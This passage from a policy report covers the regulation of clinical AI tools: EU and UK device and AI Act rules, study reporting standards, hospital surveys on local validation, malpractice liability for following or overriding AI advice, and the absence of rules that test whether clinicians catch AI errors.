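These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*National Law Review*, 2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the AI Act itself lists, including the triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices.

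Article 14 of the AI Act may never apply directly to most medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed revising the device rules and moving medical devices to a different part of the Act. The Act's high-risk requirements would then apply to these devices only if the Commission added them to device law. Supporters want to spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules. The change would also remove the only explicit mention of automation bias from the requirements that medical AI has to meet.

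### The United Kingdom

In Great Britain, AI tools for diagnosis come under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, and the AI Act does not apply. These regulations derive from older EU law and place much diagnostic software in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers can certify their own products. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has long planned to move such software into higher classes.

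Since June 2025, manufacturers have faced stricter duties to monitor devices on the market and report serious incidents. In September 2025, the MHRA set up a national commission to recommend new rules for AI in health care.

NHS safety standards in England also require both the manufacturer of health software and the organisation that installs it to keep a record of possible hazards and how they have reduced them. A qualified clinician must take responsibility for this work. Over-reliance on the software can be one of the hazards, and the standards leave the clinician to decide whether training is an adequate response or whether the hospital should test how staff respond to errors.

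### Reporting and appraisal standards

Researchers have developed their own standards for studies of medical AI. A journal may require authors to follow one, but following it does not give anyone permission to sell or use a tool.

| Standard | What it covers |
|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Reports of studies that develop or test a prediction model |
| PROBAST+AI (2025) | Appraisal of prediction models for quality, risk of bias and relevance to the reader's patients |
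| STARD-AI (2025) | Reports of studies that measure diagnostic accuracy |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Reports of early, small-scale use in live care |
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Reports of randomised trials |

A study can report every item on the TRIPOD+AI checklist and still show that a model is useless. The report on the first Epic sepsis model at Michigan was valuable because it described the patients, the definition of sepsis and the poor results clearly enough for others to judge them. Readers can then use PROBAST+AI to decide how far to trust a result, for instance by asking whether any of the model's inputs were unavailable at the time of the prediction.

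DECIDE-AI is the most useful standard on reliance. Researchers who follow it should report how often users agreed with the tool, why they departed from its advice and, where relevant, whether they changed their minds after seeing it. Those who follow CONSORT-AI should report how the clinician and the AI interacted and whether they analysed the tool's errors. These items would help readers of the randomised trials work out whether a tool failed because it was inaccurate or because nobody acted on it.

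*Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI* (López Medina, Oliveros-Navarro and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 46 frameworks and found that 88% were mainly for research rather than for decisions about real-world use. Only 11.4% met the reviewers' standard for rigour, which required tests on independent external data and attention to study design. Human oversight was the least common of the ethical principles the review looked for, appearing in 24.4%.

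The figure for rigour is less alarming than it looks, because a reporting checklist is meant to make authors disclose whether they tested a model externally, and it can do that well without requiring the test. The reviewers also classed AUROC, sensitivity and specificity as measures of internal validity, and calibration and predictive values as measures of external validity, but researchers can calculate any of these on internal or external data. The low figure for human oversight is more meaningful, and even the frameworks that include the principle may not require evidence that oversight works.

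### What hospitals test for themselves

Because accuracy varies so much between hospitals, a national clearance cannot replace a local test. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) used a 2023 survey to measure how many hospitals test locally. Of the hospitals surveyed, 65% used predictive models. Among those, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias. Only about 40% of all the hospitals surveyed therefore used models they had checked for accuracy locally.

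The federal government's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* reports higher figures for 2024, with 82% of hospitals that used predictive AI evaluating it for accuracy and 74% for bias. Local testing may have become more common, but both surveys relied on self-reports, and a hospital can truthfully report an evaluation whether it ran a six-month silent trial or spent an afternoon comparing a few alerts with patients' charts.

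Hospitals with fewer resources are less likely to test their models. This is a problem because most hospitals get their models from the company that supplies their electronic records, and these may have been built on data from quite different patients. A small hospital may also have too few sepsis cases to measure a model's accuracy precisely. It could pool its data with similar hospitals, provided they use the same version of the model and the same threshold.

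The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group. It recommends that hospitals set up a governing body for AI, validate tools locally, assess them for risk and bias, monitor their quality, train staff, and report safety events confidentially. It does not set a minimum accuracy or a maximum share of errors that staff may miss. The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital does not lose its accreditation for ignoring it.

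### Liability for following or overriding the tool

If a patient is harmed, the clinician, the hospital and the manufacturer may each be liable. In the United States, a patient who sues a doctor for negligence generally has to prove that the doctor fell below the accepted standard of care and that this caused the injury. Using AI does not change that test. A doctor can be liable for accepting a wrong output or dismissing a correct one if a competent colleague would not have done so.

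*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) examines doctors' liability when an AI tool recommends something unusual, such as a higher dose of a drug than normal. A doctor who gives the normal dose is probably safe from liability, even if the patient would have done better on the higher one. If the doctor gives the higher dose and the tool was wrong, the doctor is likely to be liable. The law therefore encourages doctors to use AI to confirm what they would have done anyway, which limits both the harm from bad advice and the benefit from good advice.

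Fear of being sued may give radiologists a reason to recall patients because of AI findings they think are false. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public to judge a hypothetical lawsuit over a missed brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient when the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had not, compared with 50% when the AI had missed it too. Real jurors would hear expert witnesses and deliberate, so the difference may not be the same size in court.

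A hospital can be liable for its employees' negligence and for its own, such as installing a tool without checking it or ignoring signs of drift. Claims against US manufacturers are harder to predict, partly because courts have not always treated software as a product. Premarket approval blocks many state-law claims against a manufacturer, but 510(k) clearance generally does not.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer's liability to the patient is not reduced when someone else, such as a doctor who overlooked the software's error, also contributed to the harm. The patient still has to show that the software was defective, although a court can presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. One wrong prediction would rarely be enough to show a defect, since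 even an accurate model is wrong about some patients.

Responsibility is easier to assign for an autonomous tool. The company that makes IDx-DR accepts liability for its diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance. Companies that sell assistive tools usually leave the final decision, and much of the legal risk, with the clinician. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* proposes compensating injured patients without requiring them to prove fault, which would help when a mistake involves both a person and a machine.

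### Whether any rule tests the review

The law relies in several ways on clinicians to catch errors, but no rule described here explicitly requires a manufacturer or hospital to measure how many errors clinicians catch.

| Rule | What it expects of clinicians | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| FDA exemption | They can review the basis of a recommendation | Usability testing in some cases |
| FDA draft guidance on AI devices | They perform well with the device | Usually a reader study, for imaging aids |
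| EU device law | They can use the device safely as intended | Clinical evaluation and control of user errors |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | They can override the output and are aware of automation bias | No set measure of errors caught |
| Joint Commission guidance | They receive training | None, because it is voluntary |

Reader studies come closest, but their main result is usually an average over cases where the tool was right and cases where it was wrong. In the earlier break-even example, a tool that was right 90% of the time raised doctors' accuracy from 75% to 82%, so it would pass. In a study of 200 scans, that average would not show that, on the 20 scans the tool got wrong, the number the radiologists read correctly fell from 15 to 11.

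Manufacturers already collect most of the data needed to show how clinicians respond when the software is wrong. A reader study records the software's output, the correct diagnosis, and what each radiologist decided with and without help. The FDA could ask for separate results for right and wrong outputs, as the planted-error experiments report them. A study with only twenty wrong outputs would give a rough estimate, so manufacturers would also need to include more scans on which their software had failed. A sepsis alert may have no reader study, in which case the regulator would first have to ask for a test of how clinicians respond to the tool's real errors.
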